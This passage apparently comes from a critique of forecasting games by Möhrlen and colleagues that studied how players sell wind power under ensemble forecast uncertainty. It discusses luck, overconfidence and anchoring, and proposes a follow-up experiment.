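Bad luck could explain much of this. The game had 12 cases according to its slides, but 20 according to the 2022 paper. With 12 cases, an average player changed about two decisions. Suppose both changes were from selling everything to selling half, and the chance of a shutdown was 50% each time. Each change would gain €5,000 if there was a shutdown and lose €2,500 if there wasn't, for an average gain of €1,250. If the two cases were independent, there would be a one in four chance of no shutdown in either, and the player would be €5,000 worse off even though both changes were good decisions.

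More players wouldn't remove this luck, because everyone faced the same cases with the same outcomes. If the ensemble indicated a high risk in a case where the farm kept running, everyone who responded sensibly lost money. The game therefore tests the forecasts on about a dozen cases, no matter how many people play.

Some players may also have misread a narrow uncertainty band as a guarantee. Möhrlen and colleagues describe a case in which the visible uncertainty was low, so players expected no shutdown and wrongly sold everything. But the forecast may have shown too little uncertainty, or the shutdown may have been unlikely, in which case selling everything was a good decision with a bad result. One case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

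Players may also have stuck too closely to their first decision, which could have hidden some of the ensemble's benefit. Möhrlen and colleagues point out that people often change their beliefs too little, and every player had committed to a decision before seeing the ensemble. But players also had a second chance to think about each case, which could have improved their decisions even without new information. A control group that reconsidered without seeing the ensemble would have separated the two effects.

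A second game, in 2021, used a better design. Players faced 20 cases with single forecasts and 20 with ensemble forecasts, in random order, and learned the outcome after each decision. They also rated their confidence from 50% to 100%, so their answers can be used to check whether they knew when they were likely to be wrong. *How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty?* (Möhrlen, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2021) reports a "similar tendency" among the first 50 players but doesn't give the size of the difference.

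In both games, players saw forecasts for one fixed lead time and received no update for the same hours before deciding. An experiment on changing uncertainty could show traders the wind farm's forecasts at 6 pm and midnight, both with an expected output of 50 MWh, and let them trade after each. Half the traders would also see the standard deviation rise from 5 to 15 MWh. Including nights when the standard deviation rose for no good reason would test whether traders pay for protection they don't need.
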